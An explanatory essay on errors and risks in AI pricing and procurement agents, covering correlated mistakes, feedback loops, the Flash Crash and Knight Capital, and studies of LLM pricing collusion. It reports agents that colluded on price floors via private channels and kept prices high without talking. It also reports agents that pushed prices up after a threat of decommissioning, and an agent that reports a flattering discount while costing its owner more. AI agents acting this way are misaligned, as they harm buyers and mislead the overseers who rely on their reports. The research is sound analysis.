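The best models have nearly stopped breaking the numerical limits in their mandates, and they rarely need a round limit to stop them haggling over an impossible deal. They still overpay within their price limit, though this should improve as models do. Mistakes that start in the data or the mandate depend less on the model.

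A capable model might flag an input that is wrong by a factor of ten, such as the price per case in the table, especially if it can look up past orders. A ceiling of $10.50 that should have been $10.00 shows no sign of error, because both are plausible prices. GPT-4o estimated the wholesale prices in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. If a real supplier relied on an estimated cost of $7.60 per part when the true cost was $8.40, its agent could sell 10,000 parts at $8.00 and lose $4,000 without breaking any instruction. The second phase of Project Vend addressed this problem by showing the shopkeeper what each item had cost.

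Gaps in an agent's mandate lead to similar mistakes. In Anthropic's office market, one agent followed what it knew of its owner's tastes and bought him a snowboard he already had. A smarter agent might ask more questions before buying, but someone has to be available to answer them.

A mandate can also reward the wrong result. Suppose the manufacturer tells its agent to get the largest possible discount from the asking price. One supplier asks for $9.50 and will come down by 5%, to about $9.03. Another asks for $11.00 and will come down by 15%, to $9.35. The agent chooses the second and reports a discount three times as large, but the manufacturer pays about $3,250 more for the order. A more skilful agent with the same instruction would look even harder for suppliers with inflated asking prices.

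## How does one pricing mistake spread through a market?

A mistake in a single order usually costs one company a few thousand dollars. It costs far more when other programs base their own prices on it, or when hundreds of agents make it at the same time. Even simple software can cause this. In 2011, two booksellers produced an extreme example with pricing rules that each used a single multiplication.

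### A book about flies for $23.7 million

In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the page and found a pattern, which he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

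If bordeebook starts at $100, profnath sets its price at $99.83 and bordeebook then raises its own to $126.84. The next day, profnath charges $126.63 and bordeebook charges $160.89. Each full cycle multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they double roughly every three days. A price of $135 reaches $23.7 million in 51 cycles.

Each rule makes some sense alone, though neither had an upper limit. Profnath presumably owned the book and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. Eisen suspects that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if a customer ordered one, so its price had to cover that purchase and leave a profit. It could hope to attract buyers at the higher price because it had far more positive ratings than most sellers.

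The book's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, ten cycles after Eisen's laboratory first saw it. The next day profnath dropped its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the book was back up to $237.19 by 23 April, so somebody had apparently corrected the price but not the rules that set it.

The same thing can happen whenever two programs each base their price on the other's. If one sets its price at a times its rival's and the other at b times, prices rise without limit when a × b is more than 1 and fall towards zero when it is less than 1. Two sellers who each undercut the other by 1% halve their prices in about 35 cycles, unless one of them has a minimum price.

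An absurd price on a web page does little harm until somebody pays it, and few people will pay $23 million for a book. A negotiating agent has the authority to pay, and its price ceiling protects the buyer only if the ceiling doesn't depend on the prices that agents have been agreeing to. Suppose parts are scarce, and many manufacturers' agents set their ceilings at 2% above the average price in the previous day's deals. If suppliers' agents refuse to sell below the ceiling, the average rises by 2% a day and doubles in 35 days, even though the metal in the parts costs the same as before. If the ceiling were fixed at $10.00, a price that started at $9.00 would stop rising after five days.

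The booksellers' programs also ran slowly, at one cycle a day, so a person had weeks to notice the rising price. At ten seconds a cycle, the same 51 cycles would take the price from $135 to $23.7 million in less than nine minutes.

### Ten errors or a thousand

A mistake can also appear in many contracts without any program reacting to another. Suppose a company uses 1,000 agents, each negotiating one order for 10,000 parts, and each has a 1% chance of overpaying by 50 cents a part, or $5,000 per order. If they err independently, about ten will overpay, and the chance that more than 20 will is less than 0.2%. The company can therefore budget for losses of around $50,000.

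Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on one model, and there is a 1% chance that the model misreads the specification they all use. The average is still ten errors, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000, which would cost $5 million. This is correlated error, in which many agents make the same mistake because they share a model, data or instructions.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. If n agents each err with probability p, and r is the correlation between any two agents' errors, the standard deviation of the number of errors is:

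√( n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r) )

If 1,000 agents each have a 1% error rate, the standard deviation of the number that err at once is about 3 when their errors are independent and 99 when they are identical. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 32, because each agent's errors are slightly correlated with those of 999 others. A company can therefore have a problem even if its agents aren't identical.

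A good track record is also weaker evidence when agents' errors are correlated. If 1,000 independent agents make no errors, their error rate is very probably below 0.3%. But if the agents are identical and all read the same specification correctly, the company learns roughly as much as it would from one agent. A shared mistake is easier to find once it has happened, though, because it appears in every contract a person might check.

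Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker but still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

### Would different models make different mistakes?

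Buying models from several companies does less to prevent shared mistakes than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In a second dataset with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but accurate models from different companies also shared errors. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

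*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, reports even more overlap between models' errors, but probably exaggerates it. It found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw.

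*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the more general objection that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline. If some questions are harder than others, even unconnected models will fail on them together. Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting only cases where both models were wrong, but one wrong answer may still be more plausible than the others.

The company that signs the contracts suffers the losses together, whether the error comes from the model or from the information it was given, but the remedy depends on the cause. Using a second model helps if the error comes from a quirk of the first one's training, but not if a faulty metal index feeds all 400 contracts or a specification is so ambiguous that every model misreads it.

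### Agents that choose alike

Agents running on the same model can make very similar choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 such agents started building a computer game at the same time. Each could choose any name for its branch, its working copy of the code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked another group to make something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program, and those working on similar projects had similar failures. Such agents may also set similar prices, as they did in Anthropic's pricing game.

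In an experiment closer to procurement, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Customers' agents could flood a supplier of scarce parts with requests in the same way. If the supplier's agent counted each request as demand, it would raise its price even though nobody needed more parts.

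Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

Shared information can cause waste even when it is correct. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave nine agents one last chance to each send a job to one of two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. All nine agents saw an accurate record showing that A was back in service. In four of the five models tested, all or nearly all of the agents chose A, so the group finished about six jobs when it could have finished eight. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents sent too many jobs to B and finished 4.9.

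Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each agent's instructions without explaining what it was for. Groups of nine agents using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol finished 5.1 jobs on average when all the agents saw the same number, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. The agents chose A almost equally often in both conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216, so the difference came from how the choices were distributed within each group. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed it. Different numbers also helped groups using Gemini, but Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna kept choosing A almost every time.

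If the servers were suppliers, nine manufacturers would learn that one supplier had reopened a production line, three of them would fail to get their parts, and the other supplier would sit idle. In further tests with Haiku and Luna, the loss disappeared when there were only six jobs or when the agents could try again in a second round, so crowding does much less harm when there is spare capacity or time.

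### One agent for everybody?

Using a single agent instead of many would remove this problem. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one of the paper's four settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. The share of agents that took any action also fell as teams grew, from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen with Claude Sonnet 5.

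In another setting, groups of users shared a food order or a travel booking, and one user had a particular request. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in only 47–67% of cases the message had reached the agent before the agent committed. Similarly, if a buyer's staff announced that a metal index was wrong, some agents could sign before reading the correction. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in a rerun without the rule.

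These teams worked on shared budgets and calendars, so the results are weak evidence about prices between rivals. They apply better to the agents within one company, which draw on the same budget and can have one coordinator. A coordinator has the same problem as a shared model, though. It would allocate the budget sensibly on most days, but if it misread the specification, every order would contain the mistake.

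### Orders that grow on the way upstream

A mistake can also move from company to company along a supply chain. The best-known example is the bullwhip effect, in which a small change in what customers buy causes larger and larger swings in the quantities ordered further up the chain.

Suppose customers buy 100 units a week from a retailer. The retailer buys from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor and the distributor from a factory. Each keeps two weeks' worth of sales in stock, assumes the latest week's sales will continue, and receives deliveries at once. In week 2, customers start buying 105. The retailer orders 105 to replace what it sold and 10 more to bring its stock up to two weeks' sales, for a total of 115. The wholesaler applies the same rule to the retailer's order of 115, and so on up the chain.

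| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Retailer orders | 100 | 115 | 105 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 145 | 85 |
| Distributor orders | 100 | 235 | 0 |
| Factory makes | 100 | 505 | 0 |

Each company triples the change it sees, so a 5% rise in sales becomes a fivefold rise in production. A week later the factory stops, though customers are still buying 105 units. Real companies smooth their forecasts and react less sharply, but their deliveries take time, which makes the swings worse because people forget what they have already ordered.

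Business schools teach this with the beer game, developed in the 1960s. Four players run the four companies and decide each week how much to order. They pay for stock they hold and for orders they can't fill. Shipments typically take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers want. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) attributes the resulting swings among human players to panic, hoarding and overreaction.

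Automated ordering with language models can reduce the bullwhip effect. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the costs of language models playing all four roles with those of more than 100 students. Without any preparation, GPT-5 mini cut the total cost by 33% and the small open model Qwen-3 4B cut it by 77%, but the older GPT-4o mini ran up roughly twice the students' costs. With better instructions, a budget limit on orders and shared data on customer demand, the best agents cut the cost by up to 80%.

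Long and colleagues repeated the game 30 times with identical customer demand. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. Judging by the reported percentages, the students averaged roughly 6,000 to 7,000, so GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than their average. Qwen-3 4B's worst run cost 2,847, far less than the students' average.

Long and colleagues also found that the agents' inconsistency grew along the chain. Across repeated games, the retailer's orders in a given week barely differed, while the distributor's and the factory's varied widely. The variation grew from week to week as well, because an odd order changes the stock that the next decision depends on. They call this the agent bullwhip. Asking the model 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't help, which suggests that the model was following a poor strategy and not just making random mistakes.

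The beer game differs from a negotiated market because its four players share one goal and don't haggle. But Long and colleagues list price fluctuations among the known causes of the bullwhip effect, and a pricing mistake is a price fluctuation. If a supplier's agent mistakenly offered a case of ten parts for the price of one part, a customer's agent that looks for bargains could order a year's supply. The supplier's purchasing agent would then register twelve months of demand in a day and order metal to match, which the metal company's agent would in turn register as a boom.

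Wrong prices also move towards the final customer. The programmer's mistake with the 3% metal increase cost the manufacturer 18 cents a part, or $720,000. If the manufacturer and two companies after it each add a 25% markup to their costs, the last customer pays 35 cents too much per part, and the error grows to $1.4 million. A company that adds no markup to the extra cents passes the error on without enlarging it.

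### Thirteen minutes in May

Financial markets have had automated trading for much longer than procurement has, and two of their accidents are unusually well documented. The US futures regulator (CFTC) and securities regulator (SEC) published an official account of the first, the Flash Crash, in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the report's summary.

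At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May, with markets already falling, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of this size by the same company, done partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

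High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then tried to sell them. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before, because they were largely selling the same ones back and forth. This was a feedback loop like the booksellers', in which each resale added to the volume and higher volume made the fund's program sell faster, even though hardly any new buyers had arrived. The price fell 1.7% in those 15 seconds.

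At 2:45:28 the exchange's software halted trading in E-minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) calculate in *The Flash Crash* that the price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and then rose 6.4% over the next 23. They conclude that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by trading ahead of slower participants.

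Individual shares had a second crisis. Many firms' trading systems were set to pause automatically after a sudden price move. One firm can sensibly pause to check its data, but many paused at once, and some left the market entirely. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder bids that nobody had expected to be used, and some shares sold for a penny. Others sold for $100,000. That evening the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% above or below the 2:40 p.m. price. A safeguard can therefore cause correlated errors if everyone uses the same one.

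### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital's accident on 1 August 2012 began inside a single company, a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a technician who installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders. The eighth still had an old, unused function, and the new orders switched it on. That function had once counted completed trades to determine when to stop, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function.

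From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error that named the old function. Nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and filled them repeatedly, making 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed buyers $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

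While looking for the cause, Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked. Those servers then began to run the old function too. Senior staff could see a huge position building up in one account, but their monitoring tool had no automatic alerts and couldn't stop the orders. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones.

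### How much are supply contracts like shares?

None of these accidents involved negotiating agents, and supply contracts differ from shares in ways that should make a crash less likely. The most important difference is that supply contracts are private. Trading programs all receive the same share price almost at once, so one bad price quickly affects thousands of decisions. Only the manufacturer and its supplier know the price they agreed for a part, so their mistake can reach other companies only through something that passes on price information, such as a price index, a benchmark built from recent deals, or a bidding platform that shows each supplier its rank.

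Privacy also makes a mistake harder to find. Eisen saw the million-dollar book well before either seller acted, because the price was on a public page. An outsider can't come across a bad price in a private contract, and there is no exchange that can see every deal and cancel the obvious mistakes the same evening.

Supply contracts are also much less liquid, meaning they are harder to resell. In the Flash Crash, high-frequency traders passed futures contracts back and forth within seconds. There is little risk of such frantic reselling when a manufacturer orders 10,000 brackets made to its own drawing, because it has nobody to pass them to. But that also means it can't easily get out of the order. Knight's loss was limited to about 7% of the value of the shares involved because there was always somebody willing to trade them, whereas brackets that fit one company's machine may be worth little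 more than scrap to everyone else.

The amount a company needs to buy also limits how much it can lose. If the chatbot with 2,000 simultaneous negotiations and a ceiling 50 cents too high finished them all in 80 seconds, its company could overpay by $10 million. That is roughly three-quarters as fast as Knight lost money, but the company would then have no orders left to place. Knight's server had no such limit, because the code that should have counted its trades no longer worked. Clauses that let agents reopen a price weaken this limit, since the same 400 contracts can be mispriced again every time an index moves.

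Correlated error is therefore probably a bigger danger in procurement than a sudden crash. It needs only a shared model, index or instruction, which many buyers already have, and it can occur without public prices or reselling. A feedback loop needs programs that can see and follow each other's prices. The bullwhip effect is real, but it develops over weeks, and better agents may well reduce it.

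Supply contracts move slowly, so a pricing mistake can last longer in them than on an exchange. E-mini prices returned nearly to their earlier level within 36 minutes because many investors had their own estimates of what the shares were worth. A wrong price in a signed contract stays there until somebody questions it. On the order for parts, the two companies have 102 days to do that before any money moves. Correcting the price costs least at the start, because once the supplier has bought its metal or the manufacturer has quoted prices to its own customers, somebody has to absorb the difference.

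## Do pricing agents coordinate without being told to?

Buyers can also pay too much when every agent follows its mandate, if suppliers' agents stop undercutting each other. Economists call a price supracompetitive if it is above the level that independent competition would produce. In explicit collusion, sellers agree to keep prices there, as a cartel does. In tacit collusion, they don't agree or communicate, but each finds that cutting its price wouldn't raise its profit. Competition law mainly targets agreements, so it may not cover tacit collusion.

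### Why a seller might not undercut

Suppose two suppliers make the same part for $8.40. Their customers buy 10,000 parts a month from whichever is cheaper and will pay up to $10.00. If both suppliers charge $10.00, they split the orders and each earns $8,000 a month. If one drops its price to $9.99, it wins every order and earns $15,900 a month, $7,900 more than before, until the other notices. If the other then starts a price war, and both sell at cost for a month before going back to $10.00, each loses $8,000 in profit.

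Whether undercutting pays depends on how long the other supplier takes to notice. If it takes three months, the undercutter gains $23,700 before it loses $8,000. If the other supplier checks prices every day, the gain is only $263, and if its software checks every minute, the gain is 18 cents. A seller that expects such a quick response does better by leaving its price at $10.00, so fast price comparison, which is supposed to help buyers, protects the sellers in this case.

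Undercutting becomes more tempting as the number of sellers grows. Five suppliers sharing the same orders at $10.00 would earn $3,200 a month each, and one that undercut the rest would gain another $12,700 a month. A head start of about eight days would make up for the profit lost in a month-long price war. With two suppliers, the head start would have to last just over a month. Patience also matters, because a seller that cares only about today's profit will undercut regardless of what happens next.

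### From pricebots to petrol stations

The pricebots that Greenwald and Kephart simulated in 1999 fell into price wars because they ignored how their rivals would react. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested programs that could learn from those reactions. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a score for each price in each situation and gradually settles on the prices that score best. They couldn't communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others responded with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to the high price. The programs also behaved this way when the sellers had different costs and when there were more sellers.

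It wasn't clear how much this mattered outside the laboratory, because Q-learning is slow. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such programs by the same rule and considered training complete only once a program's preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds in a row. At one price a day, those rounds alone would take 274 years. Some later studies also attribute the high prices to the programs not having explored enough alternatives.

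German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, but nobody published a list of the stations that used it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. An earlier version of the study reports that margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at those with local competitors. In markets with two stations, they found an increase only if both had adopted it. If the software had just been better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have benefited too. The pattern fits weaker competition better, although it can't show how the software weakened it.

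### Two sentences in a prompt

Language models can set prices without long training. In the main experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents each set the price of one product for 300 rounds. Each received both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Neither was told how demand depended on price or that its competitor was a program, and neither could send messages.

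In this simulated market, which many later studies reuse, each unit costs $1.00 to make. Two sellers competing independently would charge about $1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about $1.92. Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In the first, they told the agent not to do anything that undermined profitability. In the second, they told it that pricing below a competitor usually sells more units. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, where the two sellers' total profit came close to a monopolist's.

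A manager could write either version without thinking about collusion. When asked, the agents with the first version also answered that lower prices sell more, so the wording must have changed how they used that information. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' notes mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one, and most came from agents with the first version. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the games and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, so trying to avoid price wars explains some of the high prices but probably not all.

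The size of the effect depends on the model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first version of the instructions and 29% with the second, and rarely reached the monopoly price. Fish and colleagues report in a later version of their paper that their results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model than GPT-4.

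Agents that can talk to each other collude more openly. In a game that Anthropic described in August 2026, three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit, sold goods that cost them all the same. When they had a private channel, one agent said in round 1 that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Anthropic also counts this as collusion, but identical prices alone are weaker evidence than an agreed floor, because sellers that undercut each other down to cost also end up with identical prices.

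Collusion is harder when buyers also bargain. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five selling agents and five buying agents trade batches of metal, each worth $80 to the sellers and $100 to the buyers. They took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. The average price was $90.52 when sellers could message each other and $87.71 when they couldn't. Sellers that could message each other asked for higher prices but made fewer trades, and they didn't earn more in total.

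A different instruction had a much larger effect. The average price rose to $96.26 when Agrawal and colleagues added a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission any agent that failed to keep healthy margins. A sales manager might well write something similar in a supplier's mandate.

### Different sellers, different data

Real competitors are less alike than the two agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment. Keppo and colleagues tested how much such differences matter, using a small open model from DeepSeek in the same simulated market. Two patient agents with the same data settled at $1.80, 22% above the competitive price. When one of them pursued only immediate profit, the average price fell to 10% above the competitive level. When one couldn't see its rival's past prices, the average was 7% above. A language model paired with a Q-learning program never settled on a stable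 price, and prices stayed within 8% of the competitive level.

With GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, the same differences between agents lowered prices less. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price, compared with 36% more when one was impatient and 42% more when one had less data. Each test had only five runs. The two patient agents also charged more than the monopoly price, so they would have earned more by charging less.

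Liang and Xu found that patient sellers usually did best, so suppliers have a reason to make their agents patient. If many suppliers do this, it will also be easier for their agents to keep prices high together.

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of sellers. They reported prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. However, they compared all of these with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as more sellers join. The table instead uses the competitive price for each number of sellers. The figure for five sellers comes from the same demand formula.

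| Sellers | Price in the experiment | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

More sellers made coordination harder. Two agents settled after 195 rounds and four after 542, while five had not settled after 1,000. But buyers facing five sellers would still have paid considerably more than under full competition, so inviting a fifth supplier to bid wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

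Sourcing pricing agents from different AI companies doesn't reliably prevent coordination either. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek with little or no reasoning. Lee scored each market from 0% for competitive profits to 100% for a monopolist's. Markets with only Claude scored 79%, those with only Gemini 72% and those with only DeepSeek 24%. Those with only OpenAI's model scored below zero because prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying.

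On average, mixing the models made no significant difference. Two Claude and two Gemini sellers together scored 92%, more than either model alone. Only the market with one seller from each provider, at 2%, was clearly more competitive than the average unmixed market. That difference is not statistically significant after the standard correction for testing seven mixtures. Lee's results suggest that a buyer should care more about which models its suppliers use than about how many different models they use.

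The information an agent receives can matter as much as the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every order, as might happen with standard parts. Agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. But when agents received summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing every 25 rounds, prices moved towards the competitive level.

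### Does anyone punish an undercutter?

The two suppliers in the example keep their price at $10.00 because each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut. High prices in an experiment don't prove that its agents would retaliate. Fish and colleagues found that their agents tended to lower their prices after a competitor did, which looks like retaliation. Tran and Yu object in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) that a seller interested only in its current profit would also partly match a price cut.

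In a more direct test, they copied a simulated market mid-run, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one round, and compared what its rival did in the two versions. In this market, a rival maximizing only its current-round profit would cut its own price by roughly 30 to 45 cents for every dollar of the first agent's cut. A rival punishing the first agent would cut by more, and the first agent should then lose money on its cut.

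Tran and Yu tested nine models as pricing agents without further training. Only GPT-5.2 punished undercutting, and it matched the cut in full. Yet under Fish and colleagues' instructions, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit wasn't significantly above the competitive level. These sessions were shorter than Fish and colleagues' 300 rounds, and prices in some were still falling, so the two studies don't quite contradict each other. Most of the other models seemed to follow rules of thumb. Many of them priced very differently when Tran and Yu multiplied every sum of money by ten, which shouldn't affect a good strategy.

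Lee saw something similar in markets that had settled. After the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini agents cut their own prices only about one time in five when a rival newly undercut them. A seller that dropped from the monopoly price to $1.50 while its three rivals kept theirs would have raised its profit by about 70%. The high prices probably lasted because few agents tried to undercut them, not because agents retaliated against those that did.

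Pricing agents can learn during training to punish price cuts, even if nobody intended it. Tran and Yu trained small models against a rival that kept undercutting them, and most of the models learned to match its price. When they paired each trained model with a copy of itself, the copies kept prices high and punished a 10% cut in four of nine cases. Even in those cases, cuts of up to 5% were profitable. Suppliers that bought the same trained agent could end up in a cartel, although its developer had only wanted it to cope with an aggressive competitor.

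A buyer pays the same high price whether or not the sellers would retaliate against a price cut, but the remedy differs. One aggressive supplier can bring prices down and keep the orders it wins if the others don't retaliate, but it may give up after its first attempt if they do. Investigators would need to test how agents respond to a price cut, since *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) concludes that reading an agent's stated reasoning is not enough to detect collusion.

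### Bans, penalties and a new seller

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. In an experiment by Keppo and colleagues, two patient GPT-5-mini agents given a general instruction to avoid collusion charged $1.04, barely more than their cost of $1.00. Garra found that a warning lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Agrawal and colleagues told sellers that somebody was monitoring their messages and that they could lose their licences, and the average price of metal fell from $90.52 to $86.24. But when the prompt also included the chief executive's demand for healthy margins, the average was $96.16, almost as high as with that demand and no warning.

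A supplier also has little reason to include such an instruction, because it earns more when prices are high and its customers can't read the prompt. Rules imposed from outside and backed by penalties avoid this problem. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules in a market where two sellers each decided how much of several products to make. Agents can collude in such a market by dividing the products between them, so that each faces less competition.

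The researchers published a document that listed the rules, the penalties for breaking them and how an offender could regain good standing. One program examined sales for signs of collusion, and another imposed the listed penalties and kept a permanent log. Neither program changed the agents' decisions directly. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without rules and in 5.6% of the 90 runs with them. Banning collusion in the prompt, without penalties, made no reliable difference.

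Garra also tried penalties, deducting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits. This brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a third seller that set prices at random lowered them even more. Both remedies are easier to apply in a simulation than in a real market. To calculate damages, a regulator has to estimate what the price would have been under competition, and no real company would enter a market to charge random prices. Still, the results suggest that changing what a seller earns from high prices is more effective than telling its agent not to coordinate.

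### Secret discounts

In most of these experiments, sellers can see their rivals' prices. Negotiated prices are normally private, which makes a cartel harder to run. Stigler (1964) argued that the main difficulty for colluding sellers is finding out whether one of them is cheating. A supplier that loses an order may suspect a secret discount, but the customer may have needed fewer parts or preferred another supplier's delivery date.

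The two suppliers show how much secrecy matters. Keppo and colleagues' model assumes that a price war, once it starts, never ends. Let q be the chance that one supplier notices the other's discount, and let d be the value today of a dollar of profit next month. Undercutting gains $7,900 now and, if the other notices, costs $8,000 in every later month. A supplier keeps its price at $10.00 only if:

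q × 8,000 × d / (1 − d) ≥ 7,900

If the other supplier always notices a discount, this holds whenever d is at least 0.50. If it notices one discount in ten, d must be at least 0.91, and if it notices one in 200, d must be at least 0.995. A supplier that borrows at 12% a year has a d of about 0.991, so in the last case it would offer the discount even though the punishment would last forever.

The buyer also has a reason to tempt suppliers to undercut each other. Most of the pricing experiments use a formula in place of customers, so nobody asks for a better offer. A company's buying agent can contact ten suppliers in a minute and offer the whole order to the first that undercuts the others. It can also make undercutting more profitable by letting unfilled orders build up. *A dynamic theory of countervailing power* (Snyder, 1996) showed that a buyer can force colluding sellers to lower their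 price this way. If customers held back six months of orders and then offered all 60,000 parts at once, a supplier that undercut the other would gain $47,400, while a month-long price war would cost it $8,000.

A well-designed buying agent would therefore be a good defence against a cartel, but many of the agents that Bansal and colleagues tested would be a poor one because they accepted the first proposal they received. An independent supplier also helps. If a fair price for the manufacturer's parts is $9.00 and its suppliers' agents settle on a price 22% higher, they will ask for $10.98, and the manufacturer can buy from the independent supplier for $10.00. This fails if the independent supplier has raised its price too. The manufacturer's agent would then raise its ceiling, and its deals would still pass every check.

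Competing suppliers' agents have no business reason to talk to each other, but the A2A standard would let them. Anthropic's seller agents needed only a private channel and three rounds to agree on price floors. A company can reduce this risk by letting its sales agent contact customers but not competitors.

### One vendor for everybody

Private prices protect a buyer less if one company negotiates for many others. This is already common on the buyers' side. Pactum negotiates for Walmart, and Liang and Xu report that Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit handle procurement negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers. A vendor that did the same for competing suppliers would know every discount they offered. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) describe a shared pricing vendor as a hub that could bring about collusion among the companies that use its software.

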